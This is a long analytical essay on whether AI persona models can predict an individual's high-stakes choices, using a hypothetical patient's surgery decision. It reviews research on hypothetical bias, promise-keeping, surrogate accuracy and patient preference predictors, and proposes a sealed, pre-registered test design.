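The two groups contained different people, so the experiment can't show how far any one person's answer differed from what they would have done. The written version also asked for a single decision instead of 20. But the gap between the groups is very large. When the researchers described the task to 88 other people, 74% wrongly expected participants to do less harm when the shocks were real.

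The gap shrank as the hypothetical version became more like the real one. FeldmanHall and colleagues first tried a longer description, then had people work through all 20 decisions, and finally also had them meet the other person and feel a sample shock. People kept more imaginary money at each step. In the last version, the 15 participants kept about as much as those in the real experiment.

*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* discusses one explanation, which is that people mispredict when calm how they will choose when emotional. If so, Ruth's answer to a one-line question about surgery would be weaker evidence of what she will choose than her answer after meeting the surgeon and hearing what the first month of recovery is like.

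### Five mice or one

People's average choice can change when the stakes are real, even if their hypothetical answers still reveal how they differ from one another. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) therefore compared the same people's hypothetical answers and real choices. Students first rated ten imaginary dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know this.

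In the real version, 16% of students didn't press the button, compared with 34% of 83 other students who only imagined the situation. The ratings of imaginary dilemmas helped predict what students said they would do about the mice, but the researchers found no clear link with what students actually did. Personality measures such as empathy didn't predict the real choice either.

This null result is uncertain. For each extra point of support for sacrificing one to save several, on a five-point scale, the odds of pressing the button rose by 114% in the imagined version and 35% in the real one. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the real version from a fall of about a third to a rise of about 170%, which includes both no link and a link as strong as the one in the imagined version. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) defended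 the study's ability to detect a link that strong. The students also put the chance that no shock would come at 55% on average, though most still felt very uncomfortable.

A larger study from the same group, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, found a clearer connection. Its 794 participants chose between letting two people receive real, painful shocks and shocking a third person instead. Their answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. This suggests that Ruth's answers to hypothetical questions would help predict her decision, but her family shouldn't treat them as the decision itself.

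### What people promise and what they do

Ruth's archive contains statements about what she will do and some records of what she did, and a model has to weigh the two. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how eight recent open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, do this.

One study used records of 42 students at a Chinese university, who each played six rounds of a game against each of five AI agents. If both players cooperated, each earned 2 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 points and the other earned none. If both defected, neither earned any. Students could talk to the agent before each round, and when they said they would cooperate, they defected 28% of the time.

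The models then predicted the students' decisions. The table shows their accuracy in rounds where the student had announced a decision.

| | Rounds | Given earlier decisions | Given earlier decisions and that round's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student kept their word | 470 | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke their word | 176 | 65% | 17% |
| All rounds with an announcement | 646 | 73% | 74% |

Adding the conversation made the models much worse at predicting broken promises, but a tester who looked only at the bottom row would miss this because overall accuracy barely changed.

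The announcements did contain useful information. In 53 rounds, students announced a move they had not yet made in that game, and they followed through 40% of the time. The models gave the announced move a 13% chance based on earlier decisions alone and a 69% chance when they also had the conversation, so they put too much weight on the announcement.

Zhang and colleagues largely corrected this by listing what the student said in each earlier round next to what they then did. The average prediction for those 53 rounds fell from 69% to 40%, which matched the students' behaviour. Ruth's family could organise her archive the same way. If she wrote in March that she would see someone about her knee, they could put that letter next to the October letter that shows whether she went.

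The models also underestimated how much the students' behaviour depended on the other player. Students cooperated in 71% of rounds with an agent that had an agreeable personality and 55% with an extraverted one, but the models predicted 65% and 63%. A model of Ruth might similarly underestimate how much her decision depends on whether she likes the surgeon.

The students had a reason to mislead their opponents, which Ruth rarely had when writing to her sister. The stakes were also low, and the models answered without reasoning first. But people make a similar mistake. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which observers overestimated how often others would keep their promises.

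Even sincere statements may predict little if they are too general. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI models with how they rated the models' responses. People who had asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, but people's priorities among general qualities such as creativity and factuality didn't predict how much they rewarded length. Using personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. Rating a chatbot is a trivial decision, but the result gives some reason to trust Ruth's specific complaint about a hospital ward more than a general statement that she values her independence.

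### Choosing between whole lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked hypothetical questions about much larger stakes in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They showed 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers varied details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

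The model's choice matched a person's choice about 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned first. Another person's choice matched 61% of the time. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their own choice 74% of the time.

GPT-5.4's prompt said only that the individuals were adults living in the United States, so these figures don't show that it understood them. It did well by picking the life that most people prefer, which means this first test uses individual choices to measure how well the model knows the majority's preference. The researchers estimate that, in an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer the same life, and that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference 86% to 92% of the time.

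The other two tests compared averages directly. One compared how much people and GPT-5.4 valued each of the 28 basic stories, and the values agreed closely. The other estimated how much income people and GPT-5.4 would give up for a longer life or less hardship at work. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's values for a longer life and for less hardship were both within 50% of the human ones. With reasoning, it valued a longer life at more than twice the human figure, even though reasoning had made it slightly better at predicting choices.

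Abdel Haq and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 facts about each person, including age, marital status and answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as whether they would rather die than live with debilitating pain. The correlation between the model's choices and people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 without reasoning, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 with reasoning. The facts clearly changed the model's choices, but didn't reliably bring them closer to the person's.

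The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish whether language models reveal the preferences of specific individuals. The participants also didn't have to live the lives they picked, so even a model that predicted every answer correctly would have predicted only hypothetical choices.

### Agents that trade for named people

A real purchase made on someone's behalf has consequences, even if they are small. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in December 2025, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents, each with $100 to spend, then negotiated 186 deals for them, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

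The number of deals doesn't show whether the employees would have made the same ones. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, the interviews also collected people's minimum prices and instructions on negotiating style. An agent that rejects $15 because its owner set a minimum of $20 is following an instruction, and the owner might have sold the item to a friend for $15.

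The owners' satisfaction is weak evidence too. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports that people with more advanced models got better results, and that those who did worse didn't appear to notice.

Some differences between people remain when agents act for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which the results agents negotiated still varied substantially depending on whom they represented. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that people's personality traits affected the agents through the instructions people wrote. But agents can differ from one another without matching their owners. Someone who bargains hard in person might write polite, cautious instructions. To test whether an agent matches its owner, a researcher would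 have to present the same offers to each separately and compare their decisions.

Some developers don't need an agent to choose as its human would. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* argues that firms should judge a negotiating agent by whether it advances their economic interests, not by whether it bargains like a human. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests whether agents fulfil a human representative's duties, such as loyalty and confidentiality, towards simulated clients. If an agent got Ruth a better price for her car than she would have got herself, she would probably be delighted, but the agent would have failed to predict what she would do.

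### When there may be no single choice to predict

So far we have assumed that Ruth would make one particular choice about the operation. Suppose instead that, awake and fully informed, she would say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, then sign the consent form on Wednesday because of when the surgeon happened to arrive. There may then be no definite answer to what she would have chosen. Real patients' stated wishes about treatment can change too.

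Some apparent wavering goes away when the question is more specific. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, about a third of participants changed their choice when they faced the dilemma a second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Someone had already received a shock by then, so the second choice was made in a different situation from the first.

People may still waver for other reasons, however carefully we describe the situation. The 74% consistency in the life-preferences study fits two very different accounts. In one, Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that everyone truly prefers one life in each pair but answers at random 30% of the time. People would then pick the life they prefer about 85% of the time and repeat their choice about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²).

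Alternatively, people might have a firm preference in 49% of cases and pick at random in the other 51%. They would again repeat their choice about 74% of the time (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5). A perfect model could always name the life a person prefers on the first account, but only about half the time on this one, because in the other cases the person has no preference. Two answers per person aren't enough to tell which account is right.

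A model could avoid this problem by predicting a probability. If Ruth would accept in six out of ten otherwise identical versions of that day, then 60% is the correct prediction. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 60% would average 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a certain yes and 0.60 for a certain no.

Holt and Laury described their participants' choices in this way. In their formula, *U* is the average value of a lottery to the person, after allowing for caution, and *μ* measures how random their choices are:

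*P(safer) = U(safer)^(1/μ) ÷ [U(safer)^(1/μ) + U(riskier)^(1/μ)]*

People nearly always choose the lottery they value more when *μ* is close to 0, and choose almost at random when it is very large. When each lottery has a 60% chance of paying its larger prize, the values Holt and Laury fitted to their data give a probability of picking the safer lottery of about 39% for the small prizes and 81% for real prizes 90 times as large. A model fitted to the small gambles that predicted 39% for the large ones would be far too low, so predicting probabilities doesn't remove the effect of stakes.

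The same probability can also describe different kinds of uncertainty. The 39% might mean that each person would pick the safer lottery 39% of the time, or that 39% of people would always pick it. Likewise, a 60% prediction for Ruth could mean that she would waver, or that she has a firm view that the model can't predict with certainty. Another box of letters might resolve the uncertainty only in the second case.

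The objection to giving only a probability is that somebody still has to decide whether to operate. The model could refer that decision to Ruth's family, but they would face the same two options.

If the 60% is correct and the family wants the best chance of matching Ruth's choice, they should accept the operation, which gives them a 60% chance. Drawing lots with a 60% chance of acceptance would imitate her wavering more faithfully, but it would match her choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). It would also leave the decision about a serious operation to chance, which she never asked her family to do.

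Simply choosing the likelier option treats both mistakes as equally bad. If operating on someone who would have refused is worse than withholding an operation from someone who would have accepted, the family should require a higher probability before accepting:

*minimum probability = harm of wrongly operating ÷ (harm of wrongly operating + harm of wrongly refusing)*

If wrongly operating is three times as bad as wrongly refusing, the predicted chance that Ruth would choose the operation must be at least 75% to favor operating, and a prediction of 60% is a reason to refuse. The family can't get that ratio from a prediction of her choice, so they have to judge how bad each mistake would be, preferably by Ruth's own values. If she would truly have wavered, neither option would override a settled choice of hers, and the family would have more reason to ask which one better fits the life she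 valued.

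## What has been learned from predicting patients' treatment choices?

Relatives and doctors already make predictions like the one Ruth's family needs. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of patients lose the capacity to decide at the end of life. Someone else must then choose for them. The patient has often never faced the situation before, and the choice is often irreversible. Medicine is therefore the closest existing test of what a persona model would have to do for Ruth. Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, so hypothetical bias is a problem here too.

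### How well relatives do

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies that tested surrogates' accuracy. In each study, patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted those answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, with little chance of waking. The patient and the surrogate each had to say whether the patient would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped.

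The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's treatment choice about 68% of the time.

We can't tell whether the surrogates' 68% accuracy is better than predicting the most common answer for every patient, because we don't know how lopsided the patients' answers were. The overall figure also mixes easy and hard scenarios, so it doesn't measure how much surrogates knew about their own relatives.

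The two usual remedies didn't help. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by law, and discussing treatment wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates are less accurate in real emergencies, when they are grieving and have to absorb medical facts quickly.

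Surrogates often project their own hopes and fears onto the patient, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025). This resembles a persona model falling back on its default, but Ruth's daughter and granddaughter probably have different defaults and can argue about them.

### A rule that ignores the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the patient as a person and predicted the majority's wish for everyone. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and refuse it otherwise. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

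In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios involved familiar things such as comas and resuscitation. Many of the scenarios gave no numerical odds, so the researchers had to judge whether phrases such as "unlikely" counted as good or bad news.

The rule is the medical equivalent of the item-mean baseline, and people who had known the patients for years were only as accurate as the rule. But the two may be wrong about different patients. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive in a coma, and a daughter may know that her mother is one of them. If their mistakes differ, a family could predict more accurately by considering both.

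Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor, which Earp and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample what treatment they would want in many situations, and record facts such as age, sex and insurance status. An algorithm would use the correlations between these facts and the answers to predict what patients who had never taken the survey would want. It might find that most young women with a background like S's would not want tube feeding to continue. To help Ruth's family, the survey would have to include an operation much like hers.

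### Resuscitation in Switzerland

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning. The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information of the kind found in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

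Vilpert and colleagues found that 58.6% of 1,430 people in the same survey programme wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 59% of the time, and the best model did about 12 points better than that. The partners apparently did no better than predicting "yes" for everyone. The podcast Code & Cure, in *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, puts their accuracy at around 58%, though the hosts were recalling from memory. They also mention that a fair number of partners answered "I don't know", which is more useful than giving a wrong answer with confidence.

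According to the podcast, age and sex were stronger predictors than the personal values in the third model. Vilpert and colleagues found that, other things being equal, women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to want resuscitation, people aged 65 to 74 were 10 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64, and people without a partner were 8 points less likely than those with one. If these differences simply add up, a widow of 74 like Ruth is about 30 points less likely to want resuscitation than a similar man of 60 who lives with his wife.

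Accuracy also depends heavily on the question. In the same survey, 92.2% of people said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought them very unlikely to regain mental capacity. Predicting that answer for everyone would therefore be far more accurate than the best model was on resuscitation.

To predict a person's answer to a question, Starke and colleagues' models needed other people's answers to the same question, as the item-mean baseline does. Ruth's family has no such answers about an operation like hers, so a model that learns from the individual is still worth trying.

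### Learning from a patient's own choices

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, a model that could be fine-tuned on a patient's emails and health records, among other possible sources. The patient could also answer questions about treatment or choose repeatedly between options that trade one good against another. After the patient loses capacity, relatives could add what they know. Besides the patient's treatment choice, the model would predict how certain the patient would be and how they would want the decision made, including how much say to give the family. By 2026, the group was still working on a prototype.

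Trade-offs are promising because they show what someone would give up, which letters often leave out. Suppose Ruth had chosen between two years at home and five years after an operation, with the chance of dying in surgery set at 2%, then 5%, then 10%. Her answers would show roughly the risk at which she would refuse the operation, which a letter saying that she values her independence would not.

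A model may need quite a few example choices to predict a patient's treatment choice. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on simulated patients. Its accuracy was 53% after five examples and 64% after ten, and then levelled off. In the main experiments, GPT-4 averaged about 70% and did better when the options differed more obviously. Because the patients were simulated, these figures don't measure how predictable real patients are.

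In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), real people decided which of two patients should receive a transplant. The paper reports that putting 20 of a respondent's choices in the prompt hardly improved language models' predictions of their other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. So the choices held enough information, but the language models failed to use it, much as they did with the survey records in Twin-2K-500. However, the fitted network had an easier task than Ruth's model would, because its test cases had the same structure as its training cases and respondents were choosing for strangers, not for themselves.

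A trial of 12 patient-surrogate pairs in August 2026 compared each patient's surrogate with a model trained on that patient's answers to varied dilemmas. The three accuracies are all consistent with a total of 60 test choices, or five per patient, and the table uses 60 to estimate the uncertainty.

| | Correct choices | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 49 of 60 | 81.7% | 70% to 89% |
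| Surrogate alone | 33 of 60 | 55.0% | 42% to 67% |
| Surrogate helped by the model | 37 of 60 | 61.7% | 49% to 73% |

The model probably beat the unaided surrogates, since those two intervals don't overlap. But the intervals treat all 60 choices as independent, and one patient's five answers are likely to be related, so the real uncertainty is larger. Twelve patients are also too few to show how often the model would be badly wrong about a patient.

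Surrogates got only four more choices right with the model's help, which could easily be chance. If everyone faced the same 60 choices, the helped surrogates were wrong on at least 12 that the model had predicted correctly. Perhaps they trusted their own knowledge more, or the model's output didn't persuade them. Either way, an accurate model is of limited use if families don't know when to believe it.

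How well the 81.7% applies to Ruth depends on how closely the test dilemmas resembled the training ones. If a patient had already weighed survival against independence several times, another such dilemma with different odds would be a new question on a familiar topic. Models have been fairly accurate on that kind of question. A test that held out every dilemma about surgery, say, and trained only on dilemmas about dementia and pain relief would be much closer to her case.

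A related project, National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns from a person's responses to scenarios, applies their priorities to new medical cases and points out inconsistencies. Its page cites an even higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, which is the same figure that *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* gives for its advance care planning agent. Agreement is an easier standard than prediction if people see the answer before they judge it, because someone who is undecided may accept any reasonable suggestion. To measure prediction, participants would have to answer before seeing the agent's choice.

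### Asking the patients who recover

Researchers on an AI surrogate project at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where Ahmad works, can check a prediction only if the patient recovers and says what they wanted.

Only survivors can be asked whether a prediction was right, which would be a serious limit even if they all remembered perfectly. Suppose doctors follow a model's predictions for 100 patients. It predicts that 80 would accept treatment and 20 would refuse. The 80 receive treatment and 50 of them recover, while the 20 die without it. If ten of those 20 would have wanted treatment, the model was wrong about ten patients who died untreated, but its accuracy score will include none of these errors because it covers only the 50 who recovered.

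The survivors' answers are a biased sample too. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of research on predicting patients' ratings of their own outcomes, warns that interviewing survivors introduces hindsight bias and that only a minority regret their treatment. If 45 of the 50 survivors said they were glad they had the treatment, a model that predicted "accept" for everybody would score 90%.

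Ahmad argues that the two kinds of error differ morally. A patient may die if a model wrongly predicts that they would refuse resuscitation, but if it wrongly predicts that they would accept, doctors and family can still reconsider further treatment. Ahmad therefore recommends penalising wrong predictions of refusal more heavily during training.

The asymmetry is real, but training is a poor place to correct for it. Penalizing the model this way would bias it towards predicting acceptance, and Ruth's family couldn't tell how much of a "yes" came from evidence about her and how much from the penalty. Ruth might also think it worse to survive in a state she dreaded. It would be better for the model to give its best estimate of the probability that she would accept, and for her family to set the threshold.

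Errors may also be more common for some groups of patients than for others. Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both mistrust of hospitals and different views about dying. A model trained on hospital records would learn the difference without learning its cause. Forcing equal predictions for every group wouldn't solve this, because some of the difference reflects what patients want.

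### When wishes change

Some patients change their minds about treatment before a prediction is needed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research on patients with advance directives which found that only about 70% of preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time.

The surrogate studies compare a prediction with what the patient says now, so they leave this problem out. As a rough illustration, suppose a surrogate has a 68% chance of knowing Ruth's present answer to a yes-or-no question, and a 30% chance that she will later reverse it, whatever it is. The surrogate's prediction would match her later answer 57% of the time:

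*0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.572*

The second part of the sum covers the times when the surrogate was wrong at first and Ruth then changed her answer to the one it had predicted. Even a perfect record of her current answer would match her later one only 70% of the time.

Ahmad calls treating outdated values as current the "frozen self" error, and suggests dating each piece of evidence and letting patients revise it. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues point out that a model could include material from the last few weeks, while an advance directive may be many years old. That is an advantage only if the recent material is relevant. Ahmad also observes that patients often work out what matters to them only by living through an illness, and someone who falls ill suddenly may leave no record of that.

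### Is it the right kind of evidence?

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal objected that it would judge what a patient wants by what other people want. Even if 90% of women like Ruth would refuse an operation, Ruth may have reasons that none of them share. The personalised predictor is a reply to this objection, since its evidence would come from the patient.

One objection to this reply is that people's writings may misrepresent them. Social media posts show the life someone wants others to see, and remarks made outside a medical setting may be a poor guide to medical choices. Earp and colleagues answer that interviews and questionnaires could replace social media, and that formal care planning has the same weakness. For example, a patient with her children in the room may stress family and faith more than she would alone.

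Both replies are reasonable, but they don't show that the more personal evidence predicts better. In the Swiss study, age and sex seem to have been more informative than personal values. Evidence about Ruth herself may therefore be right less often than evidence about women like her. Her family could use both by starting from what women like her usually choose and moving away from it as far as her own record justifies.

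### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped to build the Swiss predictor, have argued that accuracy isn't enough to respect a patient's autonomy. They think it also requires understanding and applying the reasons behind her wishes, which takes experience of her as a person. Other critics add that patients may care about how a decision is made and who makes it, as well as which treatment they get.

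Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know what a patient would want even if nobody knows why. Their example is a grandfather who would not want treatment in a coma if his chance of full recovery was below 25%. Surrogates' low accuracy also suggests that they don't often understand a patient's reasons well enough to predict from them. And a model could point to evidence that humans can assess, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

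The email is the strongest part of this reply because a family can check a real letter themselves. Ruth might have preferred that her daughter make the decision, even if her daughter chose wrongly and a machine would have chosen correctly. A model could try to predict that preference too, but it is simpler to ask people while they are well.

Earp and colleagues want the predictor to find treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, but the accuracy figures for surrogates and predictors measure only whether a prediction matches the patient's answer. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* found that older Swiss adults who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A predictor that reproduced their answers would score well even if those answers rested on an overestimate.

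### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

*Proposing a Better AI‐Powered Solution to Predict Patients' Preferences* argues that the personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. It is unnecessary if a patient's digital records contain relevant evidence of her wishes, because people could use that evidence directly, and unhelpful if the records contain no such evidence.

Earp and colleagues respond that a model could search far more material than a relative could remember. That answers only part of the objection, since a search tool could find the passages and leave the prediction to the family. The harder case is a record with no clear statement but hundreds of faint clues, where a model would be useful if it could combine the clues better than a person can. The evidence so far is mixed. Statistical formulas extracted information from survey records that language models missed, so faint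 clues do exist, but interviews on one topic hardly helped GPT-4o with another. The second half of the dilemma is a serious worry for an operation that Ruth never discussed.

Other critics would rather spend the money on advance directives, in which people state what they want. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences treatment decisions at the end of life.

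No preference predictor has yet succeeded in clinical practice. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) attributes this more to their design than to their accuracy or ethics. Developers have treated them as elaborate advance directives, with a few general preferences meant to apply to every situation. But doctors treating a severe brain injury need help with particular decisions at particular times, as the prognosis becomes clearer and the family comes to understand it. The surgeon couldn't tell from a single "yes" from Ruth's model whether she would still want to continue if she had a stroke during the operation.

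Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that families and doctors might feel morally or even legally obliged to follow a successful predictor, and could no longer rely on their own judgment of what is best for the patient. The surrogates in the August 2026 trial showed little sign of such deference, but they were answering hypothetical dilemmas and faced no legal pressure. Earp and colleagues would keep the tool optional and leave humans responsible for the decision.

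They also report a suggestion by two of their critics that answers several of these objections. A model could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, and the patient could then correct it. The family would have the patient's own decisions to follow instead of a forecast, along with a record of the model's mistakes. If Ruth had crossed out three of twenty predictions, all about living in a care home, her family would know to doubt the model's other answers about care homes.

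## What test would justify relying on a persona model for a high-stakes decision?

Ruth never corrected a draft directive, and nobody can compare her model's choices with her own while she is unconscious. Her family would have to rely on a test of the same method on people who can still choose. No one appears to have run such a test on decisions as serious as hers, but researchers have used most of its parts separately.

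A clinic for planned surgery would be a good place to run the test. Many older patients there understand the risks and will decide within weeks. Researchers can record the model's prediction before each decision, and because the decisions are real, hypothetical bias doesn't distort the score.

### Before anyone chooses

The researchers first define which decisions count, such as whether a patient over 65 accepts a planned operation with at least a 2% chance of death. Without a fixed class, they could change the error rate just by changing the mix of cases. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. The agent succeeds 35% of the time overall if the harder task makes up three-quarters of the work, and 65% if it makes up a quarter. Including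 easy decisions, such as whether to accept pain relief, could make a persona model look more reliable in the same way.

The researchers then freeze the base model, its settings, the prompt and each patient's record. A result applies only to the version that produced it, and a newer version isn't always better, as the audit of simulated Lithuanian employees showed. Freezing the record also keeps out later messages that reveal the patient's decision, such as "I've told the surgeon yes." For health forecasts, *LifeLong Digital Twin* (2026) recommends keeping dated versions of the evidence and limiting what a model can access at each date, so researchers can later check what informed each prediction.

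Next, the model estimates the probability that each patient will accept, and an independent party keeps these predictions sealed until the patients have chosen. Patients, relatives and surgeons shouldn't see them, because a patient who hears that she is likely to accept may be influenced by the prediction.

Sealing predictions also stops researchers from adjusting the model to fit the outcomes. Ye and colleagues fixed their materials, baselines and analysis, and sealed their twins' predictions, before loading people's real ratings of each other. In that planned round, the plain twins' predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.231. The team designed a second round after seeing the outcomes, and it produced a higher correlation of 0.277. The improvement may be real, but only a new sealed test could confirm it.

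### Collecting the choices

The researchers collect decisions over several months so that a single persuasive surgeon or bad week on the ward can't determine the result. They score the decisions patients sign rather than what they tell an interviewer. They also follow everyone who postpones or drops out, because patients who waver may be the most likely to leave, and excluding them would make patients look more predictable than they are.

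A week or two after each decision, the testers ask the patient again so that they can judge the model against the patient's own test-retest consistency. They ask before the operation because its result could influence the answer.

### What the model has to beat

A high score has several possible explanations, and each comparison below tests one of them.

| Compare the persona model with | If the persona model does no better |
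|---|---|
| A generic persona on the same base model | The personal record isn't helping |
| The most common choice among similar patients | Knowing what most people choose would do as well |
| A spouse or close friend | The family could ask someone who knows the patient |
| Its own predictions after an identity swap | The predictions would fit another patient equally well |

A generic persona based on demographics can be about as accurate as one based on a person's own answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a reanalysis of Twin-2K-500 in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with up to 500 of each person's own answers. The sample was too small to rule out an improvement in correlation.

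The comparison should also include a simple rule based on the person's own past choices. In the study by Ye and colleagues, a regression on questionnaires and past ratings predicted how much each pair would like each other with a correlation of 0.330, better than any of the twins. When the researchers gave the twins their owners' ratings of earlier partners, the twins relied too heavily on those ratings. Their predictions correlated with their owners' ratings at 0.284, but at only 0.005 when the researchers supplied someone else's past ratings. For surgery, the simple rule might use whether the patient has accepted operations before.

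The spouse or friend gets the same medical facts as the model and gives a probability in private, before the patient meets the surgeon. Researchers then count the patients for whom only the model was right and those for whom only the spouse or friend was right. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing AI agents that manage networks, uses this kind of paired comparison. Suppose that in 100 decisions, only the model is right in 20 and only the spouse is right in 10. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten, so the model's ten-point lead would be weak evidence that it predicts patients' choices better than their spouses do.

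In the identity swap, the researchers exchange predictions between patients of similar age, sex and health who face similar operations. They can also swap one part of the input at a time. When Ye and colleagues replaced a simulated conversation with another pair's, the correlation with real liking disappeared. Most of the correlation remained when they gave a different person's description to the model that rated the conversation, so the useful information was mainly in the conversation. In the surgical test, swapping only the letters would show whether they add anything to the medical facts.

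### Making the test unfamiliar on purpose

Many patients will have discussed a similar decision before, so an average score mostly reflects familiar cases. To test the model on a new topic, researchers can remove every passage about health from a patient's record and then have the model predict her health decisions. Removing passages at random would make the test too easy, because a remaining email about a care home might reveal much of what a deleted letter said.

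A persona model can be much less accurate on a new topic. In the study by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B predicted people's updated views on zoning with 62% accuracy when given an interview about zoning, but with 25% accuracy when given one about surveillance cameras. Other pairs of topics may be more closely related, so a tester should hold out several topics in turn.

Researchers can also hold out periods of a person's life. They might stop the record on the day a patient retired and predict the choices she made afterwards. If accuracy falls a little each year, the old evidence is probably becoming out of date. A sudden fall after a bereavement suggests that the person's way of choosing changed. Researchers don't have to wait for the later choices, which have already happened, but they have to keep anything written after the cut-off out of the prompt.

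Researchers can also write scenarios meant to reverse the person's usual answer. Someone who always refuses to leave her house might agree to go if her daughter became ill and needed her. A model that has learned only the usual answer will get every ordinary scenario right and miss every reversal. Researchers should keep the scenarios that failed to change the person's mind, or a model could score well by predicting a reversal whenever a situation looks strange. Because the person's answers are hypothetical, this test can expose a weakness in the model but can't replace testing it on real decisions.

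Finally, the researchers plot accuracy against distance from the data. Readers who haven't seen the predictions could judge how close each patient's record comes to the decision. In this invented example, the model looks good overall:

| Closest material in the record | Decisions | Persona model correct | Most common choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same choice with different odds | 100 | 90 | 75 |
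| Another choice on the same topic | 100 | 82 | 74 |
| Choices on other topics | 100 | 74 | 75 |
| Choices on other topics with much lower stakes | 20 | 13 | 15 |
| **All** | **320** | **259 (81%)** | **239 (75%)** |

Ruth's operation belongs in the fourth row, where the model did slightly worse than the simple rule. Twenty decisions are too few to show that the rule is better, but they give her family no reason to prefer the model.

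### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose a model makes no errors in *n* independent decisions. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

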